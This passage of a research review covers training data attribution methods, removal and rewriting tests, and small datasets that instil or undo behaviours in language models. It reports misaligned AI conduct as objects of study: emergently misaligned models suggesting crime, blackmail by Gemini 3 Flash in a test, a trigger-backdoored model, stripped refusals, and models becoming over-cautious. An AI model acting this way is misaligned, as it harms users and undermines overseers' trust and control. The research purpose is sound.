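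Some of these results were worse than those of BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words. BM25 found the reflexive sentences every time, though it did worse than the best influence method on most other tests. Among the influence methods, K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction) was the most consistent, and gradient similarity without curvature was the weakest. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and the models were small, so larger ones may give different percentages.

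Values are harder to trace this way than grammar, because no single response defines them. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence scores pointed mainly to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

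Kowal and colleagues instead measured a concept inside the model. As a layer processes text, it produces a list of numbers, its activations a, and earlier research had found a direction v in these numbers that corresponds to an "evil" persona. They set f = v · a, the strength of the concept in the model's activations, and kept the rest of the influence formula. With this f, the top-ranked data for the revenge answer was about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

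To test the rankings, *Concept Influence* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty maths. Each had previously made models behave badly in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of a dataset could make the model more "evil" than training on all of it. For insecure code, the model's "evil" score, given by a language model judge, rose from about 1% to about 10%.

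Half of each full dataset was harmless, and a good ranking removes that half first, so the selected subset would be more harmful than the full dataset even if every bad example were equally influential. The result therefore doesn't prove that a few examples caused nearly all of the misalignment. A random sample of the bad examples alone would be a better comparison. Kowal and colleagues do report that some bad examples produced more misaligned models than others, so the removal of harmless examples probably doesn't explain the whole result.

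### Preference pairs

For DPO, the influence formula contains the training weight from the previous section. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, leave out the curvature and obtain

influence of a pair = β(1 − σ(m)) × [v · (g_A − g_B)]

Here m is the model's current implied reward gap, g_A and g_B are the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and v is now the average direction in which a separate set of validation pairs pushes the model. The training weight is β(1 − σ(m)). Even a heavily weighted pair has zero influence if it pushes the model at right angles to v, and negative influence if it pushes against v.

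Zhang and colleagues scored the influence of 5,000 preference pairs on two small models, divided the pairs into thirds by score, and continued training on each third. The middle third gave the best results. The lowest third made the models worse at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. The highest third increased the average reward gap on new pairs, but the loss on those pairs eventually rose too, because a few gaps grew very large while many others shrank. Widening a gap that is already large barely reduces DPO's loss. An increase from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by 0.007, whereas a decrease from 0 to −1 raises it by 0.62.

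People disagree about which responses are better, so 3,000 validation pairs are only a rough guide to what they want. A very high score may therefore mean that a pair matches the quirks of the validation set. The scores also describe a model at one point in training, while a pair's weight and gradients change as training continues.

How useful an example is also depends on the model being trained. The pairs that suited one Pythia model overlapped more with those for other Pythia models than with those for models from other families. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's ratings, which are the same for every model, usually worked less well than selecting them for the specific model. On one test, Llama 3.1 8B beat its SFT version in 84.0% of comparisons after training on the 64% of pairs selected for it, compared with 77.6% after training on all the pairs and 80.6% after training on the same number chosen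 by GPT-4's ratings.

Computing influence scores for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours even for a model with a billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues made that selection with two substitutes that took five minutes. One is the reward gap m, and the other is how much lower a pair's loss is under a model trained on the validation pairs. Keeping pairs in the middle range of both reproduced 70% to 78% of the selection based on influence. Two random selections that each keep 64% of the pairs would share 64% of their pairs, so the substitutes match the influence scores less closely than the percentages suggest.

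### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples during training. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a training prompt's influence on a test prompt as the dot product of the gradients of expected reward for the two prompts. Estimating either gradient requires new responses from the current model. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, generating a batch of responses took 320 seconds, while computing gradients and updating the model took 36 seconds.

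Zhu and colleagues avoided most of this computation by generating several responses to each prompt once, before training, and reusing them with importance weights. They compared gradients by cosine similarity because gradient size varies with response length and success rate. At each stage of training, they ranked all the maths prompts by influence on the target tests and trained on the top 10%.

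After 500 steps, the model trained on the selected prompts averaged 69.5% on the two target tests, while a model trained on all the prompts needed 1,000 steps to reach 69.4%. The selected prompts gave no clear advantage on tests outside the target. The comparison counts training steps, so it leaves out the time spent on scoring.

Reusing old responses also leaves some prompts without a usable score for ranking. If the starting model failed every attempt at a prompt, the stored advantages for that prompt are all zero. The prompt still has no usable score later in training, even though the improved model might sometimes solve it and learn a great deal from it.

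### Gradients, probes and judges

Influence scores are expensive enough that researchers often replace them with activation probes, which look for a chosen direction in the model's activations. Kowal and colleagues show that two common probes are simplified versions of their own method. Ignoring the curvature, along with how changes to the parameters alter the activations, leaves only the match between v and the change in activations that an example calls for. "Projection difference" estimates this as

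v · (activations for the training response − activations for the model's own response)

An even simpler version, the "vector filter", drops the second term, so the model does not need to write its own response. But the filter can then give a high score to a response the model would have written anyway and so would learn little from.

A language model can also read each training example and rate how likely it is to teach the behaviour. This method doesn't require access to the trained model's parameters.

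| Method | Work for each example | Time for 1,000 examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | One gradient | 1,161 seconds, plus the curvature | Favours large gradients and surface similarity |
| Projection difference | One new response and two sets of activations | 142 seconds | Less reliable when the examples don't resemble the behaviour |
| Vector filter | One set of activations | 57 seconds | Also ignores what the model already does |
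| Language model judge | One reading by the judge | Depends on the judge | Gives the same rating whichever model is training |

At the speeds Kowal and colleagues measured on a dataset of extreme opinions, scoring OLMo 3's 2.27 million SFT examples would take about a month with influence functions and a day and a half with the vector filter.

The methods that need less compute work well when harmful examples look harmful. Kowal and colleagues applied them to a real collection of chatbot conversations, a small share of which were toxic. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score (67) as fine-tuning on the full set, and lowered the "evil" score from 2.3 to 0.8. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty maths data. A wrong answer to a sum doesn't look malicious, so only a method that models the effect of training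 on it has much chance of linking it to the model's later behaviour. A judge that rates examples for malice would probably miss it too.

Rosser and Lee compared the methods on a mixture of harmless data and data known to cause emergent misalignment. The judge was best at finding the harmful examples, followed by a probe. This kind of test favours a judge because the harmful examples are labelled by their content. On ordinary behaviours of OLMo, where nobody knew in advance which examples were responsible, the methods mostly failed the removal tests described in the next section. A probe did better on the harmful compliance that Goodfire studied in OLMo 2 7B, where retraining without the preference pairs it flagged significantly reduced the behaviour.

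Probes and judges also require someone to name the behaviour first. Kowal and colleagues tried to avoid this in a very small model trained to write hostile text whenever a trigger appeared. They compared the model's internal features before and after that training and used the new features as directions. These directions ranked the trigger examples well above the harmless ones, without any information about the trigger. It is still unclear whether this works in a large model, where ordinary fine-tuning changes many features at once.

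Different methods often rank training examples differently. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, scores from ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 with those from Concept Influence on three of the four datasets, and generally less with those from the probes. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, ranked about 8,500 preference pairs for a reward model, once with curvature and once without. The two rankings largely agreed on the most harmful pairs, but their agreement on the most helpful pairs was little better than chance.

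*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make about a dataset. A developer who reports that 300 examples caused a behaviour should therefore name the method used and say how many of those examples also rank near the top under a different kind of method.

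## Testing whether a value depends on a few examples

An influence score is a prediction about training, so the direct way to check it is to retrain the model. If a model's refusals depend on 300 examples, a model trained without those 300 should refuse noticeably less than a model trained without 300 random ones. Several teams have made this comparison on language models. In some cases the top-ranked examples mattered a great deal, but often they mattered no more than random ones.

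### The removal test

A full removal test has six steps.

1. Measure the behaviour in the trained model, using questions that played no part in the ranking.
2. Rank the training examples by their estimated contribution to the behaviour.
3. Remove the top-ranked share, say 10%, and retrain from the same starting model with the same settings.
4. Remove random sets of the same size and retrain, several times.
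5. Add the top-ranked examples to training data that doesn't produce the behaviour, and check whether it appears.
6. Repeat the procedure on a dataset in which the researchers planted the cause themselves.

The random sets control for shorter training as well as for the loss of data. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on an attribution method, points out that a smaller dataset means fewer training steps when the number of passes through the data is fixed. The result to report is therefore the difference between removing the ranked examples and removing random ones, not the drop from the original model.

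Repeated runs matter because retraining gives a slightly different model each time. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, retrained 12 times for each condition, combining four random initialisations with three orderings of the data. One of their main results is a fall in misaligned answers from 45% to 40%. A single run of their test collects only 440 answers, so a gap of 5 points would be about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

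If removing the top-ranked examples doesn't change the behaviour, either the behaviour doesn't depend on a few examples or the ranking missed them. The removal test alone can't distinguish these cases, which is why it helps to plant examples that cause a known behaviour and check whether the ranking finds them.

### A case with a known answer

Rosser and Lee built such a case before they tested OLMo 3. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then used each attribution method to select half of the data to remove.

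| Method that chose the 6,000 examples | Risky examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

Removing random examples lowered the rate by 4.8 points. Removing examples by their EK-FAC ranking lowered it by 6.6, so the ranking accounted for only 1.8 points. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so 1.8 points is about one standard error. Unlike the probe and the judge, EK-FAC did not clearly outperform random removal.

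Comparing activations removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC did, but the retrained model showed half as much misalignment. Some risky examples may matter more than others, or one of the two retrained models may have been unusual. Either way, the number of bad examples a method catches doesn't reliably predict how misaligned the model will be after retraining.

### Seven behaviours of OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee then applied the same methods to behaviours whose causes nobody had planted. Retraining OLMo 3 on all of its SFT data for every comparison would have taken far too much computing, so they sampled about 25,000 examples, roughly 1% of the data, with the same mix of data types. They started from the midtrained 7-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

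They picked seven behaviours on which the fine-tuned model differed from the midtrained one:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

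For each behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to 100 questions. The team removed the top-ranked 10% of the examples, about 2,500, and in a second round the top 25%. Removing the top 10% did no better than removing examples at random, except for refusal. Removing the top 25% did little more.

In one apparent exception, the model cited ethical frameworks much less after the team removed the examples that the probe had linked to them. But that model also scored like the midtrained one on every other behaviour, so the retraining had probably failed to turn it into an assistant.

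The most striking failure was that removing the top-ranked 10% of documents didn't make the model use the phrase "your feelings are valid" any less. Only about 50 of the 25,000 documents (0.2%) combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", so the 2,500 removed could easily have included all of them. Some may still have ranked too low to be removed, because the judge was instructed to ignore each document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, and could have overlooked obvious cases. A cleaner test would be to use a keyword filter to delete the 300 or so documents containing "feeling".

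For the behaviour of presenting both sides, the team also removed increasing shares of the data in the judge's order. The behaviour declined just as fast as when they removed examples at random.

A stricter test showed that the top-ranked refusal examples can produce refusal as well as sustain it. A model trained only on coding problems refused no more often than the midtrained model. When the team added these examples to the coding problems, the resulting model did refuse, and more often than the model trained on the full sample minus its top 10%.

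For a developer, the study means that deleting a tenth of this data, as ranked by any of these methods, won't remove a liberal lean. It doesn't follow that the lean would survive the loss of any tenth, because the team tried only a few of the possible sets. Small effects could also have gone unnoticed. If a behaviour shows up in half of 100 answers, two models have to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. (The judge scored most behaviours on a scale instead of counting them, so this is only a rough guide.)

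The smaller training run also limits the conclusion. The retrained model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 and 14.5% for the midtrained model. A low score for a behaviour may therefore mean only that the model failed to answer the question.

### A bad ranking or no small set to find

Influence rankings get worse when the responsible examples are rare. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. For each harmful response they collected from the model, they checked whether the top-ranked training example was one of the 20.

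With 20 harmless examples in the mixture, three influence methods ranked a harmful example first for 92.5% to 95% of the responses. With 230 harmless examples, they did so for 0.1% to 7.3%, below the 8% expected from picking at random. The harmful examples still affected the model trained on this larger mixture, which complied with 90% of harmful requests, compared with 0.5% for a model trained only on harmless data. A simple comparison of the model's activations still ranked a harmful example first for 98% of the responses.

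Half of the data in the known-answer test that mixed financial advice with harmless conversations was harmful, so a method that passes that test could still fail on a pattern found in 0.2% of documents.

Li and colleagues give several explanations for the failures. One is that the damping term is much larger than the curvature. If the loss curves in only a few directions, the inverse of the damped curvature is nearly the same in all the others, and the influence score does little more than compare gradients. Consistent with this, the methods with and without curvature performed about equally badly in their tests. But the argument is incomplete, because training gradients lie mostly in the few curved directions, where the inverse still differs. Another explanation is that fine-tuning doesn't reach a clear minimum, as the influence formula assumes it does. The accuracy of the rankings fluctuated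 during training, which supports this explanation.

The third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that the formula measures changes in parameters, and these don't track behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data each moved the parameters a distance of 0.13, but compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.24 percentage points after the harmless data and 91 after the harmful data. Distance is therefore a poor guide to behaviour. However, an influence score also depends on the direction of the movement, because it multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the behaviour, so the comparison is weak evidence against the formula.

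Poor rankings can't explain all of the OLMo 3 results. The judge and the probe passed the known-answer test but still did no better than random on six behaviours. Models trained only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, also presented both sides and leaned liberal, so no small set of political examples can be necessary for the liberal lean. Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mostly elicited habits the model already had. When they repeated part of the test on a model without midtraining, removing examples worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

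### Removal with a measurable effect

The experiment by Paulo and colleagues is the best evidence that influence scores can predict the results of retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, all harmful, and the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%.

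The ranking was informative throughout, not only at its ends. When they split the ranked data into tenths and trained a model on each, the most influential tenth produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points less. Fewer training steps didn't explain the removal results, since repeating some of the remaining examples to make up for the deleted ones barely changed them. Scores worked best on the model that produced them, but scores from other models also had some predictive value.

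Even so, deleting the most influential fifth of the data removed only about a ninth of the misalignment. A random 5% of the examples was enough to produce the full rate of misalignment, so the remaining 80% was still 16 times as much data as the model needed. Some examples can therefore have more influence than others even when deleting them has little effect.

Goodfire obtained a much larger effect from the preference data of OLMo 2 7B. Removing the 30,000 pairs (8% of 378,000) that a probe ranked highest reduced harmful responses to requests with a formatting instruction by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced them by 78% but slightly worsened performance on grade-school maths. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and leaving out the data from the worst four reduced harmful responses by 84%. For the smallest removal, a judge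 model and a gradient-based method did better than the probe.

Removing pairs from the preference data probably had such a strong effect because the pairs taught opposing behaviors. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the reverse was true. Removing pairs from one side changes the balance between the two, whereas the career-advice examples all taught the same behavior.

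### How influential examples can be dispensable

In the invented refusal model from the first section, the effect of deleting examples depends on how many opposing examples the data contains. Suppose the training data for one kind of request contains 100 refusals and one compliance, all with equal weight, so the model refuses 99% of the time. Deleting 50 refusals lowers the rate only to 98%. If the data instead contains 100 refusals and 100 compliances, the same deletion lowers the rate from 50% to 33%, a drop about 17 times as large.

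Redundancy also distorts the ranking. In the first section's example, the only home-address refusal appears twice. Deleting both copies lowers the refusal rate by 67 percentage points, but the influence formula predicts a drop of only 22, or 11 for each copy. Statisticians call this masking, because each copy hides the importance of the other. A method that ranks examples one at a time may place both copies low, or only one above the cutoff, and the removal test then shows almost no effect. Removing the 100 highest-scoring examples may therefore do less damage than removing a different set of 100.

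Deleting thousands of examples is also a much larger change than the tiny change in weight that the influence formula describes, and retraining means the deletion can affect every step from the beginning. Luo and colleagues varied the weight of the selected examples in training to see whether the behaviour changed steadily with it. If the formula held over that range, giving more weight to examples with positive influence would have strengthened the behaviour, and giving them less would have weakened it. They found no consistent pattern, and in some cases the behaviour changed in the opposite direction from the one the formula predicted.

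### Rewriting the responses

Rewriting an example's response changes what the example teaches, which can matter even when deleting the example does not. In the case of 100 refusals and one compliance, turning 50 of the refusals into compliances leaves 50 refusals and 51 compliances. The refusal rate falls from 99% to 49.5%, while deleting the same 50 lowered it by one point. Deleting a refusal removes a gradient toward refusing, and rewriting it as a compliance also adds a gradient toward complying.

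Luo and colleagues studied this mainly through abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models on the same 64,000 examples and computed influence scores from 300 separate questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. For each model, they selected the 1,600 examples (2.5%) with the most positive influence on abstention and the 1,600 with the most negative. They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their responses. All runs used the same data order, so reshuffling couldn't explain the differences.

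Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects in all four models, but replacing their responses with statements such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer" had a clear effect. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Positive-influence examples rewritten | Negative-influence examples rewritten |
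|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

When Luo and colleagues rewrote the responses to agree to answer instead, abstention fell more than when they rewrote random examples in the same way. The effect of rewriting generally grew as they raised the number of examples from 800 to 3,200, but the effects of deleting examples or giving them extra weight did not.

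The models also became somewhat too cautious. After the examples with negative influence were rewritten, the share of OLMo 2 7B's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions fell from 77% to 68%.

Some of the advantage of influence-selected examples over random ones may come from their topic. A random example is often a coding or maths task, and declining to do it teaches little about unanswerable questions. To test this, the team also selected examples whose prompts looked most unanswerable according to the model's activations. These worked about as well as the influence-selected examples for weakening abstention, but much less well for strengthening it. Many of them probably already contained a suitable refusal, so there was little to change.

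Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports the same contrast for two stranger behaviours. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers fine-tuned its base model on 10,000 prompts from the OLMo data, using responses from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the original dataset. Both behaviours appeared with the Gemini responses but not with the original ones.

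The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. For doubts about the date, they chose the 734 prompts for which either the original or the Gemini response mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 for which either response involved role-play. Using Gemini responses on only these prompts was enough to produce the behaviour, while using the original responses on these prompts and Gemini responses on all the others removed it. Yet when the researchers dropped these prompts altogether and kept the other Gemini responses, the behaviour barely changed.

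A removal test alone would have made these prompts look unimportant. Google DeepMind suggests that after the removal, the model still learns the behaviour from related behaviour in the remaining responses. The team doesn't know whether this happens through milder versions of the same habit or through a general impression of what kind of assistant the model should be. A replacement response prevents this by showing the model what to do instead.

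A large effect from rewriting a few examples shows that they could change a value, but not that the value came from them, because their original responses may have contributed nothing. The Gemini experiment gives stronger evidence of where the behaviour came from, because the Gemini responses to the chosen prompts also produced it when the rest of the data was from another source.

Changing the training responses doesn't always work either. When Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from their training documents, the share of answers with bold text didn't fall. This result is hard to explain and worth replicating, because even if the model used bold before fine-tuning, it then trained on answers without any.

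### The worst possible deletion

All of these experiments remove a set of examples that some method ranks highly. A stricter test of robustness is to search for the most damaging set of a given size. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) did this for Chatbot Arena, where deleting two of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model.

Trying every pair of votes would mean fitting the ranking about 1.65 billion times, and larger sets are out of the question. The team therefore used an approximation. Each vote n gets a weight of 1 if it stays and 0 if it goes. Let dₙ be the rate at which the leader's advantage over the runner-up changes with that weight, which is the influence of vote n on the gap between the two scores. The gap after deleting a set S is then approximately

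original gap − Σ dₙ, summed over the votes in S

Because the estimate is a plain sum, the most damaging set of k votes is the k with the largest dₙ, which a computer can find by sorting.

Surprising votes have the most influence, for the same reason that wrongly ranked pairs carry the most weight in DPO. If a strong model has a 90% chance of winning, a defeat produces a gradient nine times as large as a win does. In both of the deleted votes, one of the two leading versions of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model. GPT-5.1 disagreed with the human voter in both cases.

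After choosing the votes, Huang and colleagues refit the ranking without them and check whether the order changes, which rules out false alarms. The approximation was also accurate in practice, since removing any set it proposed for the nine datasets changed the leader. The method can still miss fragile rankings because of masking, so finding no such set doesn't prove that a ranking is robust.

Random deletion can miss how much a ranking depends on a few votes. Deleting 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 of them, left the same model on top in 77 of 100 trials. Deleting 1% at random never changed the leader in any of the other datasets, although deleting 18 well-chosen votes out of 10,501 changed it in a web development arena. A model developer who tests only random deletions could likewise miss that a value depends on a few examples.

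Near-ties account for much of the fragility. Suppose two models are compared 10,000 times and one wins 5,001 to 4,999. Deleting three of the leader's wins puts the other ahead. If the score is 9,900 to 100, it takes 9,801 deletions. When Huang and colleagues removed every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required deleting 38 votes instead of two. Without the second- to fifth-placed models, it required deleting 63, which is still only 0.1% of the votes. With dozens of models in the arena, most votes have little effect on how any particular pair ranks. The most robust ranking, MT-bench, covers only six models and uses expert raters and carefully designed questions. Changing its leader required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes.

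A language model's behaviour should usually be harder to overturn than a leaderboard ranking, partly because a refusal rate of 99% is far from a tie. The language model also learns the same behaviour from many examples and may have learned it before fine-tuning began, while each model on the leaderboard has a single score that depends entirely on the votes. The approximation also works much better for the leaderboard, because its loss has one minimum that every refit reaches, whereas retraining a language model gives a different result each time.

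These differences don't guarantee that a model's values are robust, because nobody has run a comparable worst-case search on a large language model's training data. If retraining without a particular set of examples repeatedly overturns a value, that proves the value is fragile. A failed search shows only that the deletions tried were not enough. The closest counterpart to a near-tie is a borderline request that the model refuses about half the time, particularly if the training data contains both refusals and compliances for similar requests. A search for fragile values should begin with these requests, since the model's behavior is least likely to change on requests it almost always refuses.

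## How small a dataset can instil or undo a behaviour

A small part of a dataset can be enough to produce a behaviour on its own. When Paulo and colleagues trained a model on bad career advice, a random 5% of the dataset, or about 295 pieces, was enough to make it misaligned. Fifty-nine pieces (1%) were too few when the model saw each one once. But when the team repeated the 59 most influential pieces until training was as long as on the full dataset, they produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did. The 59 least influential pieces, repeated as often, had almost no effect.

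The number of examples needed to instil or undo a behaviour therefore depends on the choice of examples, how often training repeats them, and what the model could do beforehand.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. When people compared responses to 300 new prompts, they rated the fine-tuned model's as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and tended to prefer them to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a test on a smaller model, increasing the Stack Exchange data 16-fold did not improve the responses.

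Some abilities needed far fewer than 1,000 examples. LIMA's training data contained only single-exchange conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in longer ones. After the team added 30 longer conversations and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46. The 1,000 examples also included 13 full or partial refusals, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that were openly or covertly malicious. It's hard to say how much the 13 refusals contributed without the same figures for a model trained on the other 987 examples.

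Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. If they are right, a small dataset can be enough because the examples only have to show the model which of its existing abilities to use.

### How superficial alignment is

The hypothesis is hard to test as Zhou and colleagues worded it, because "knowledge" and "format" have no exact meaning. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) instead use the length of the shortest computer program that can reach a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The program can contain training examples, extra parameters or a prompt, so this measure covers all the usual ways of adapting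 a model. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

Training examples take up little space in such a program because the model itself can compress them, and text it predicts well needs few bits. At an assumed 2 bits per token, LIMA's roughly 750,000 tokens would take about 190 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on maths, translation and following instructions, and found that 151 kilobytes could be enough for strong performance on some of these tasks.

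Their results also help the hypothesis's critics, among them Lambert, who object that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more training than LIMA had. Getting the best scores from a model that had only been through pretraining typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training, programs that were shorter by several orders of magnitude reached the same scores. Pretraining had put those scores within reach, but the remaining work was far more than 1,000 examples could hold. (These lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program may exist that nobody has found.)

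None of the three tasks involves values. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) did test safety, by giving a pretrained model only the superficial part of what an aligned model had learned. That was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but it left a gap in grade-school maths and truthfulness. So the hypothesis may fit refusals better than it fits the abilities LIMA was mostly about.

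### One maths question

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests another team's claim that reinforcement learning on one well-chosen maths question can improve a model about as much as training on a full dataset. The tests used two models and covered logic puzzles as well as maths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 (competition maths), SynLogic (35 types of logic puzzle) and Operation (one section of another puzzle benchmark).

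| Model and test | Before training | One selected question | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

The training was larger than "one question" suggests. It lasted 300 steps with a batch size of 128, so the model learned from tens of thousands of its own attempts.

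Wu and colleagues found that a single question helps only where the model is already strong. They measure strength by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a pass@16 of 81%, so it can be strong by this measure even though it usually fails on a single attempt. Qwen was strong at maths, and both models were strong on Operation and weak on SynLogic.

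Llama's failure on MATH500 is weak support for this, because even the full dataset added only six points there. SynLogic is a better test. The full dataset raised Qwen's accuracy by 41 points, so the model could learn these puzzles, but it did not learn them from a single example. However, Qwen failed all its initial attempts at the selected puzzle, so they provided no gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore tried puzzles that the models solved between one and five times in 16 attempts. Accuracy then rose on puzzles of the same type, but not on other types.

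Qwen's accuracy on MATH500 also rose when Wu and colleagues rewarded its answers at random. It reached 57.5%, a gain about two thirds as large as the one from the selected question. Qwen had probably seen some of these problems in pretraining, since it could often complete their exact wording from the first part. But random rewards also raised its accuracy on Operation, to 53.6%, and the team found no sign that either model had seen those puzzles. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from making the model use an ability it already had.

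### One refusal

A single training example can restore refusals that fine-tuning has removed. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several safety-trained models on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They then trained each model for ten passes on one example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant briefly declines. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse.

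| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

One refusal example was still enough to undo the effect of training on 1,000 harmful examples. It also worked on models that had learned a useful task alongside the harmful data, with little loss of that skill. Llama's score for writing database queries fell from 97.3 to 97.1. The GPT-4.1 test used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't accept fewer.

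An algorithm picked the refusal from 256 candidates, but the choice did not matter very much. On Llama 2 7B, where harmful fine-tuning had raised the failure rate to 95.2%, the team tried 14 refusals one at a time. Three general ones lowered the rate to 0.3% or less. The least effective, a refusal about malware, still lowered it to 16.4%.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by showing that the refusal's gradient is concentrated in a few directions. Just 20 directions account for 86% of its squared size in Llama 2 and 95% in Qwen2.5. They conclude that safety occupies a small subspace of the model's parameters, which one example is enough to cover. The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because each token contributes only one direction to a layer's gradient, so any example a few dozen tokens long would have a gradient concentrated in a few dozen directions. The similar effects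 of refusals on unrelated subjects are better evidence that they push the model in the same direction.

All three models in the table ended up refusing harmful requests more often than the originals did. The tests of useful tasks show that the models don't refuse everything, but these tests use database queries and exam questions, which are clearly harmless, so they can't show whether the models became somewhat too cautious. The models had also learned to refuse before the harmful fine-tuning. LIMA's starting model had no such training, and after fine-tuning on data that included 13 refusals, it still responded unsafely to 4 of 10 malicious prompts. The models and tests are too different for a close comparison, but restoring a refusal habit probably takes much less data than creating one.

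Small datasets can also undo a behaviour. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that training on a single prompt can weaken refusals across 15 models.

### Narrow data with broad effects

In the last two experiments, the researchers measured behaviour close to what the examples taught. Emergent misalignment is stranger, because bad data on one subject changes how the model behaves on others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting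 a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

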